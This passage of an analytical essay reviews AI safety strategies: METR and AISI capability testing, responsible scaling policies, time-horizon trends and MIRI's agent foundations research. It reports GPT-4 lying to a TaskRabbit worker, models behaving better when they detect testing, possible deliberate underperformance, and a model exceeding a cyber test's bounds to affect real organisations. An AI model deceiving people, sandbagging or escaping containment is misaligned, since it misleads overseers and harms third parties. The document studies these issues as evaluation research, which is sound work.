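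A better condition would concern conduct that Anthropic cannot redefine. The bet would have failed on its own terms if the company found strong evidence that a model was dangerous and released it anyway because a rival was about to release something similar. It would also have failed if Anthropic kept such evidence from governments and other companies, since sharing what it learns is much of the reason for having a careful company at the frontier. Outsiders would need to see the test results to judge either case, and they depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to show them.

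## Early tests for dangerous capabilities

In 2022 Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, started a team to test the capabilities of companies' models before their public release. The team, called ARC Evals, was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. In December 2023 the team became a separate nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

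The team mainly used *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. It was counting on companies and governments to act on the results. People in 2022 disagreed about whether AI would become dangerous in five years or fifty, and a general worry gave nobody a reason to stop building larger models on a particular day. But a company that would never agree to stop unconditionally might agree to stop if one of its models could copy itself to new computers and pay for them. Sceptics could sign the same promise as people who expected this soon, because the sceptics thought they would never have to keep it.

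The early tests could succeed only if they detected a dangerous ability before it did serious harm and somebody then acted on the results. Unlike RLHF, a test gives people information about a model without changing how it behaves.

### The GPT-4 tests

OpenAI gave ARC Evals access to early versions of GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could survive on its own by getting money, copying itself to other computers and avoiding shutdown. A language model only writes text, so the researchers connected it to simple software. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action, the software or a researcher carried it out, and the model read the result and proposed another. The researchers divided this into smaller tasks and observed where the model failed.

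GPT-4 failed often enough that ARC judged it ineffective at surviving on its own. One episode became famous anyway. The model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal this, then claimed to have a vision impairment. GPT-4 could evidently produce a useful lie, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the site for it, so the episode is poor evidence that it could have planned and carried out the deception alone.

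The failures were less reassuring than they sound. ARC did not have the final version of GPT-4 and had not trained the model for these tasks, so a more determined group might have got it to do more. Small improvements in reliability also make a large difference on long tasks. If surviving takes ten steps that must all work, a model that manages each step 80 percent of the time will complete all ten about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95 percent per step, it will complete them about 60 percent of the time.

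The work showed that outsiders could test a model for dangerous capabilities before its release, but OpenAI had made no public promise about what it would do if GPT-4 had them.

### From tests to promises

METR promoted responsible scaling policies as a way to attach consequences to the tests, which had lacked them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It sorted models into levels of danger and set security and release requirements for each level. Anthropic said it would pause the training of more powerful models if it could not meet the requirements in time.

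Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called responsible scaling policies "pauses done right". He thought a company would more readily agree to stop under stated conditions than to stop immediately, and that the conditions would give campaigners something definite to demand. Simeon Campos, who works on risk management for AI, called the policies risk management done wrong. He argued that people in other dangerous industries first decide how much risk is tolerable and then make the company show that it is below that level, whereas Anthropic had listed tests and safeguards without saying what chance of disaster it was accepting. He also disliked the name because it implies that continuing to scale is responsible.

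Christiano, who had helped develop the idea, took a middle position. He thought good policies could reduce the risk a great deal, but that voluntary ones were no substitute for regulation, and that a world united on the problem would do better to enforce a long global pause. All three verdicts were early, and they differed mainly over whether companies would keep their promises once doing so became expensive. In 2023, no company had yet been in that position.

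Governments took up testing quickly. In November 2023 Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests companies' models by agreement with them. The United States created its own at about the same time. Laws followed, and in January 2026 METR published a guide for laboratory staff to the rules on frontier developers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but lets them set the thresholds.

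The idea spread quickly, given that a small nonprofit had been trying it out in 2022. But a government can require a company to have a policy without requiring a good one, so the spread of these documents is only an intermediate outcome.

### Should testers publish what they find?

Supporters of testing recognised one of its drawbacks early. A tester who shows that a model can nearly do something valuable also shows investors and engineers what to pursue. In July 2023, at the ARC Evals team's request, Christiano explained why he still favoured sharing test tasks, results and observations about what made AI agents work.

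He thought agents built from language models were a comparatively safe route to powerful AI, because much of their reasoning is in written steps that people can read. He also applied the overhang argument to these agents, writing that low investment in them left "dry tinder". He expected that "increased [language model] investment now will significantly slow down progress later".

Ngo quotes this passage in *What just happened?* as an example of what he considers slippery reasoning, in which people do the thing they fear so that others will do less of it later. He adds that this reasoning is in tension with one of Christiano's best-known arguments, that AI will improve AI gradually and continuously, which implies that the effects of an early push compound.

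Events so far fit Ngo's picture in this dispute better than Christiano's. METR later estimated that the length of software tasks leading models can handle doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recently about every 3.6 months. Investment also rose enormously after 2023, and progress sped up. Christiano could answer that the slowdown is still to come, or that a later start would have produced an even sharper acceleration. Both are possible, but his forecast gave no date for the slowdown.

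That counts against one argument for publishing, but it doesn't show that METR's own publications caused much of the acceleration. They certainly reached the people who could have caused it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting METR's chart endlessly, and quotes an engineer at Google DeepMind who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". The chart could encourage investors as well as alarm legislators. Since companies were already advertising their models' abilities, METR probably added more to the public's understanding than to the race, but nobody has measured either effect.

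### Measuring progress in hours

The chart shows each model's *time horizon*, which has nothing to do with the evaluation horizon of a bet. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers first estimate how long an expert takes over each task. They then record which tasks a model completes and fit a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

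chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the time an expert takes, H is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model has a 50 percent chance of success, so a model with a 27-hour horizon can't be relied on to complete a 27-hour task. If b is 1, that model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 7 hours and 21 percent of the time on tasks of 100 hours.

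METR published the first version in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR (2026) revised and enlarged the set of tasks in January and found the same seven-month doubling over the long run. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it.

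Ajeya Cotra, who had recently joined METR, had this problem when she checked her own predictions. In January she had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

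In November, METR published new results from longer and harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The comparison is rough because the tasks are new, but Cotra's January guess now looks about right and her March correction looks premature.

Had the seven-month trend continued from one hour in March 2025, the figure would have been about 7 hours in November 2026 (2^(20/7)). The acceleration is real by METR's measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the commenter ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The horizons were less certain, because a consistent error in the task times as large as the difference between one person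 and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes recent progress more impressive.

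The more serious doubt is whether results on software tasks with clear answers generalize to other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam criticizes other people's extrapolations more than METR's own measurements, but policy arguments often rely on those extrapolations.

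METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to MIT Technology Review's account as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But some newer models were "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish, partly because people have to grade it.

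Two other methods were failing by early 2026. METR had been running trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without, but developers began to refuse to take part or to withhold the tasks they most wanted AI's help with, so the trials probably understated how much AI speeds people up. Models could also usually tell when they were being tested and behaved better when they could tell, which is a problem for any test of how a model will act. A capable model could also deliberately do worse on a test of its abilities, which would undermine the assumption, made in every evaluation since GPT-4, that a model that fails was trying to succeed.

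### How the promises changed

Anthropic revised its scaling policy several times. In October 2024 it raised the maximum gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its own framework saying that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The largest change came in early 2026 with the third version of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that the risk was under control.

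Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed this change among Anthropic's recent failings. He added that Anthropic had also been the first company to write a second, weaker framework, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Dario Amodei replied publicly in October, defending both changes as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

Campos's argument on this point was stronger than Hubinger's, at least for voluntary policies. The original promise was valuable because it would apply when stopping was inconvenient, and Anthropic withdrew it as the models approached the abilities it had been written for. There is a case for Hubinger's view, since the 2023 policy was a guess about systems nobody had seen, and a company that stops alone may lose its place to one that tests less. But everybody already knew about rivals in 2023.

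Test results have still affected releases. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone with basic training to make a biological weapon, so it released the model with stronger safeguards than before. Amodei says the company keeps strict biological safeguards partly because of worrying results in trials that compare what people can do with and without a model's help. He also lists the delay of the Mythos model among decisions that cost Anthropic money. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, but thinks that in several cases the company had to make them for other legitimate reasons.

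In each of these cases the company added protection or waited. That was probably valuable in biology, where a single misuse could be catastrophic. But it is much less than the bet's supporters wanted, since they hoped a bad enough result would stop a company from going further. The clearest stoppage of 2026, OpenAI's autumn pause in training, followed a containment failure rather than a test result.

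The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold doesn't necessarily mean weakening it, since testers learn which measures were badly chosen. But when a company can rewrite the thresholds it has to obey, outsiders have to check every revision.

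### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they might pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

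A safety argument that relies on the limits of a model's abilities no longer holds once models exceed those limits. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, so a 27-hour horizon would become one of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. METR's two conclusions that autumn, that the risk was low and that abilities were rising fast, are consistent, but the second means the first will not hold for long.

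On 5 November METR published two more documents, based on much greater access. One of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to AI research probably caused most of the increase. Even the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

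This estimate is almost exactly at one of Anthropic's thresholds. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in July, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities advance, or the company expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains it. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who had not worked on METR's report, read it alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

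Because the range is 1.3 to 3 and the threshold is 2, more careful reading cannot show whether the threshold has been crossed. The policy would need a rule for uncertainty, such as acting once there is a 20 percent chance that it has been. Without such a rule, the company can put off acting until it is certain, even though its evaluators say they cannot provide certainty.

Outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is the old worry about sharing capabilities, now raised by a developer. It may well be sincere, but the redactions leave the public with much less than half of the reasons for METR's conclusion.

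### How independent are the testers?

Amodei proposed in September that every leading AI company give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had about 35 staff for a company of thousands and close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR has itself disclosed the social ties. It accepts no cash from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models.

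Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. The charge that METR cannot be critical is harder to maintain after the October review. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any of it, but METR reported that the company removed nothing and that METR's conclusions stayed the same. A tester can evidently say unwelcome things under these terms, but it cannot insist on access the next year. Outside testing also depends on people inside the company who will talk to the testers, so OpenAI's dismissal of researchers in a dispute partly about contact with METR is a bad sign, whoever was right.

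This is a stronger form of the 2023 complaint about cover. When a reviewer accepts a "low risk" conclusion, the company gains some of the reviewer's credibility, and many people will remember the conclusion and forget the reservations.

### The British cyber tests

Unlike METR, AISI is legally and financially independent of the AI companies, and its results are easier to understand than METR's. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through a range representing a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

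On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest cybersecurity range, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

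AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models some extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public can get them to do. It is still strong evidence of capability, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would do that only about one time in 20 (0.78¹²), so the real rate is probably higher. But a perfect score doesn't show how hard a network the model can beat, so AISI again needs a new test.

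Testing at this level is itself hazardous. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that Mythos 5, given a simulated network and a live internet connection, had gone beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. Its actions affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 2023 a researcher had to operate a website for GPT-4, but by 2026 testers had difficulty keeping the model inside the test. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in these tests.

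### Shared evidence, or a record of the rise

A supporter of the bet can point out that people arguing about AI risk now start from common measurements. Anthropic's warning to investors, the British cyber agency's advice that organizations reassess their defences, and several laws all draw on testing models for dangerous abilities. A critic can reply that the line on METR's chart rose faster after METR began tracking it, and that when models approached a threshold, developers usually responded by adding a safeguard or setting a new threshold.

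Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Companies would probably have tested for hacking and weapons anyway, since a disaster would be bad for business, and Britain might have set up its institute without ARC's example. But companies would have had less reason to publish their results in a form that others could compare. METR therefore probably gave testing a head start of a year or two and raised the standard of openness while governments were deciding what to ask for. That is a substantial contribution for a team of a few dozen people. It doesn't amount to restraint, though, and there is little evidence that testing has slowed any company by more than months.

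Some of the claims behind the bet on early tests can now be judged. ARC showed within a year that outsiders could test a leading model before its release. Companies and governments adopted thresholds, mostly within three years. The tests have also given warning in at least one field. AISI recorded models' progress from weakly defended to hardened networks as it happened, although that progress took only eight months, which gives the owners of real networks little time to prepare. The claim that companies would commit themselves to stopping looked correct in 2023 but has looked wrong for Anthropic since 2026.

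It is still unclear whether the tests would catch an ability that could cause a catastrophe, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are a reason not to assume they would. The hope that governments would step in where companies did not is also unproven. Governments have begun to require frameworks and issue warnings, but the real test will come when a result is bad enough that a government has to decide whether to block a model its developer wants to release.

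## MIRI's mathematical research on agents

METR and AISI can measure what an AI system does without a theory of how it reasons. MIRI spent much of the 2010s looking for such a theory. More than ten years later, people who know the work well still disagree about whether it was deep, irrelevant or part of a reckless plan.

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its founders wanted to build AI smarter than people as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. As MIRI recounted in a 2024 strategy update, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. In 2013 it made mathematical research its main work.

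### An ideal agent

In this research, an agent is anything that forms beliefs about the world and chooses actions to reach a goal. *Agent foundations* is the attempt to work out mathematically how an idealised agent should reason and choose, before anyone builds a powerful one. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the method in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He imagined designing a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for the obstacles that remained. More computing power would not remove these obstacles, so they were places where the theory itself was missing.

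One obstacle appears when a program plays a game against an exact copy of itself, and each player can cooperate or cheat. Both copies will make the same choice, so cooperating seems sensible. But to work this out, the program has to compare what would happen if it cooperated with what would happen if it cheated. Its code already determines which it will do, so one of these cases is mathematically impossible, and ordinary probability theory does not explain how to reason about it.

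Soares used formal logic because mathematicians already had good tools for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7", not because he expected practical AI to run on logic. He granted that real systems would rely on rules of thumb, but argued that a rule of thumb that approximates something unworkable will probably not work either. He later compared early design mistakes in AI to a small decision in the 1970s that still causes security holes, about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text.

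### Logical induction

The best-known result of this research concerns mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gave the example of the probability that a particular digit of pi, too far along for anyone to compute, is a 7. Standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because mathematics already fixes the answer, but a sensible person would say about 1 in 10.

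In September 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for giving such answers. In this method, every mathematical statement has a ticket that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The ticket's price is the probability the method assigns to the statement. Simple computer programs trade the tickets while a slow process of proof settles which ones pay. The method sets the prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

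Suppose the ten tickets for a distant digit of pi, one for each possible value, cost 12 cents each. A trader who sells one of each collects $1.20 in total and has to pay out exactly $1, for a certain profit of 20 cents. To stop traders from repeating this on digit after digit, the method has to make the ten prices add up to about $1. If they do, but the ticket for 7 always costs 30 cents, a trader who has noticed that 7 comes up a tenth of the time can keep selling that ticket at an average profit of 20 cents. Its price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, unless the digits have a pattern that some trader can find in time.

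The first trade enforces logical consistency and the second enforces learning from experience. MIRI had a separate paper on each property. Logical induction achieves both, although Soares wrote that the simple methods for achieving them turned out to be incompatible.

The guarantee applies only in the long run, however, and the method is far too slow to use. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had objected that a system could meet the standard in the earlier paper on consistency and still assign complete certainty to a statement it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct the error with more computing time. Logical induction has the same weakness, which is serious if the purpose is to make a real system safe. When people complained about the speed, Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He counted a very slow method as progress because no computer could run the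 existing ideals of perfect reasoning, even in principle.

### The review of 2016

Open Philanthropy had trouble judging this work, so it organised an unusually thorough review. MIRI chose five recent results, somewhat favouring work by newer staff, as Open Philanthropy had asked. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, read the four results that had been written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also read them. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the case for the research.

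Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The main exception was a paper on computer systems that check proofs about systems like themselves. Its outside reviewer thought only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

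Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, which would have met much of MIRI's funding needs, but gave $500,000 for one year instead. It cited MIRI's early and detailed writing on how to give AI the right values, the shortage of people qualified to judge the research, and the time MIRI's staff had put into the review.

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" but said most of the criticisms were reasonable. Soares agreed that neither of the two papers that led to logical induction was very compelling by itself. MIRI was interested in the conflict between the two papers' methods, which a reviewer with only one of the papers could not see. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction itself, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for secrecy.

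Soares had also predicted an 8 percent chance that outside reviewers would rate the paper on learning from experience "good". According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI thought reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence. Suppose that important work of this kind gets a poor reception 80 percent of the time and unimportant work 90 percent. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the work was important should then lower that to 47 percent after a poor reception (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9)). But an organisation that gives bad reviews little weight for this reason can't give good ones much weight either, unless they come from people who are hard to please.

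### How one good review changed the funding

Within about a year, such a review came from a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in safety, who was very positive about logical induction. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. It raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget.

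The review changed the verdict less than the size of the grant suggests. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a "much more robust" case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. One well-informed person's enthusiasm is decent evidence for that claim, but weak evidence that the research was probably useful. Open Philanthropy also gave a reason for the grant unrelated to logical induction. It had by then made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

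In 2017, Dewey estimated that if this research reached maturity and little other safety research existed, there was about a 20 percent chance it would significantly help people build safe AI. Allowing for other approaches, especially training AI to reason in ways people approve of, he put the chance that it would be very helpful at about 10 percent. He still wanted to fund some of it, because nobody else was likely to.

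| Year | Grant to MIRI | Open Philanthropy's stated view of the research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Limited progress and limited potential |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Still sceptical, but with a better case that it might be extremely valuable |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | Much the same pros and cons as before |
| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | Much the same pros and cons as before |

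In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy explained that a committee had set the size of the grant by combining its members' judgments. It gave the same explanation in 2020. According to MIRI (2020), Open Philanthropy's support by then came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 percent of MIRI's expected budget. Part of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

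The four grants add up to $14.6 million, about half of what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy's published reasons show one modest change of mind about the research, in 2017, rather than the steady growth in conviction that a reader would infer from the amounts alone. The later increases may reflect committee members' unpublished opinions, or just that Open Philanthropy had more money and was more willing to spend it.

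### MIRI's verdicts on itself

MIRI announced its largest grant in April 2020. That December, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant a mostly secret programme that MIRI had started in 2017 to find a new way of building AI that would be easier to align and would not depend on the usual machine learning methods. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong.

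Agent foundations was a separate line of research that MIRI continued, though critics sometimes cite this update as MIRI's verdict on it. In the same update, MIRI praised two new pieces of mathematical work: a framework for agents whose boundary with the world is not fixed in advance, and a theory of reasoning for agents that cannot imagine the true state of the world.

However, Soares wrote that he stopped the newer programme because the field was "working under a deadline", so research that moved too slowly was not worth continuing even if it might eventually succeed. That reason matters for the older programme too.

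After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, MIRI applied the same reasoning more widely. In 2023 it prioritized policy and public communication, seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction, and politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the change. She thought research was still MIRI's greater strength, and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators develop safety standards.

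In June 2024 the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to work independently. MIRI praised the team's work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

Commenters on the announcement asked for a proper account of what had gone wrong. One asked why an organisation that wanted a halt would drop the kind of research a halt was supposed to make time for. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed. Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should use the extra time to find ways to make people smarter, then let those people work on alignment. MIRI's leaders therefore seem to have doubted the approach itself as well as whether the work could be finished in time.

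### The disagreement in 2026

Richard Ngo has argued for the research more strongly than MIRI's leaders now do. He thinks it is going well and that people often take decades to recognise deep science. In *What just happened?* he says he wants to use a better understanding of agents to align the neural networks that companies are already building, whereas MIRI originally aimed to build a new kind of AI from a complete theory. Ngo's aim does not require deep learning to fail, so it at least answers the advisers' warning of 2016.

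A commenter on the essay before *What just happened?* doubted that intelligence could have a simple theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that physics, life and computation had all looked too messy for a simple theory until somebody found one. People who do not yet understand a subject can hardly tell whether it is really messy. This is a good reason to let some people try, but the same reasoning would justify looking for a simple theory of almost anything.

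A less expected doubt came from a man who entered the field very early and whose work led to one of its better-known results, on how programs can cooperate by proving things about each other. He wrote that agent foundations did not have "much connection to the alignment of AIs that are being developed now". He called it an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to say whether it deserved money or prestige. His doubts deserve considerable weight because he likes the research and can claim some of the credit for it.

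Wei Dai, the computer scientist who had declined to invest in Anthropic, objected to the plan behind the research. He wrote that MIRI had intended for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher, and that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded that attempt. When Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, Dai cited its plans from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and a former researcher who had told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious effort to build powerful AI. He acknowledged that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited AI that would carry out one decisive task.

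MIRI's documents partly support Dai. Its 2013 bylaws allowed it to build such an AI itself "as necessary", and a strategy document from late 2017 describes a trusted team building a limited version. But "as necessary" suggests a last resort, and other commenters thought Dai had overstated how firm the plan was.

Ngo answered that the plan "failed gracefully". Its first step was to solve agent foundations, and if MIRI could not do that, it would never reach the dangerous part. If MIRI succeeded, it would understand agents much better and could reconsider. OpenAI, by contrast, began by putting money and computing power into systems that nobody understood.

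Ngo is right about what happened, since MIRI did not build a powerful AI and its mathematics does not appear to have sped up anyone else's work on one. But MIRI's plan failed at the first step, and it would have been most dangerous after a partial success, if MIRI had learned enough to build a powerful agent but had missed a flaw in the agent's goals. A confident small team might then have gone ahead and built it. Another commenter asked what discovery about agents would help with alignment without also helping people build more capable AI. Ngo said he had some intuitions about this but admitted a gap in his argument.

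### Can the "decades" defence fail?

Another participant in the discussion gave historical examples of work that was recognized late. He wrote that Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation received almost no attention at first, and that mathematicians overlooked Gabriel Sudan's 1927 discovery about computable functions until 1979.

Neither case helps the argument for agent foundations very much. The logician Alonzo Church reviewed Turing's paper within about a year and gave the Turing machine its name. Twelve years after the paper, engineers in Manchester ran a program stored in a computer's memory. MIRI has already been doing full-time research for 13 years. Sudan did wait half a century for recognition, but Wilhelm Ackermann published a similar result in 1928, so overlooking Sudan's work did little harm to mathematics. Overlooking safety research until after people need it could do much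 more harm.

Slow recognition also usually means that outsiders have failed to appreciate something that insiders understand. That could explain the unenthusiastic reviews of 2016, but not why Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team and knew the research as well as almost anyone, lost hope in it.

Defenders also conflate two claims, that the research is good science and that it will make AI safer. If recognition takes 30 years from 2013, it will come in 2043. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AI with general human-level ability would arrive in nine years, in 2032. If that forecast is right, a defender who asks for decades may still be able to argue that the research is good science, but can no longer justify funding it as safety work.

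Some invented figures show how much the lack of results so far should count. Suppose a sympathetic observer in 2013 thought the approach had a 30 percent chance of being sound. If it was sound, it had a 5 percent chance each year of producing its first useful result for people who build AI. Even a sound approach would then have a 51 percent chance of producing nothing useful in 13 years (0.95¹³). After 13 such years, the observer should lower the chance that it is sound only from 30 percent to about 18:

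(0.3 × 0.51) / (0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7) = 0.18

But the chance of a useful result within the next six years would be only about 5 percent (0.18 × (1 − 0.95⁶)). If an international halt gave researchers 30 years, the chance would rise to about 14 percent. The case for agent foundations as safety research therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can slow AI down. Someone who believes that the research could work and that AI can be slowed down has more reason to fund it than someone who expects powerful AI in a few years.

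Besides waiting, we can learn more by applying the theory to real AI systems. In 2017 Dewey said the evidence most likely to raise his estimate would be an example of somebody using a complete mathematical description of reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He had found none. A defender could reply then that the relevant systems did not exist yet. Now they do, and Ngo wants to apply the theory to them, so his version of the bet should be testable much sooner than MIRI's was.

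For example, a theory of agents should help predict when a trained network will pursue one goal consistently and when it will behave more like a collection of habits. Researchers could write down the theory's prediction for a new model, then test whether it was more accurate than an experienced engineer's guess. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as agent foundations. When a commenter praised recent work on games with many agents and on defining agents through cause and effect, Ngo counted both as agent foundations. He may be right, but it is hard to judge a field if people can decide afterwards that successes in neighbouring areas belong to it.

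AI may shorten the wait for a verdict on this research. One person who at first opposed the team's departure from MIRI wanted the research to be ready for a time when AI could help with it. AI systems can now prove difficult theorems, so a shortage of mathematicians is becoming a weaker excuse for slow progress. If AI helps solve the field's main open problems and nobody learns anything new about real systems from the solutions, that would count heavily against the research as safety work. It would also count against the research if the problems turn out to be too vague for anyone to state precisely.

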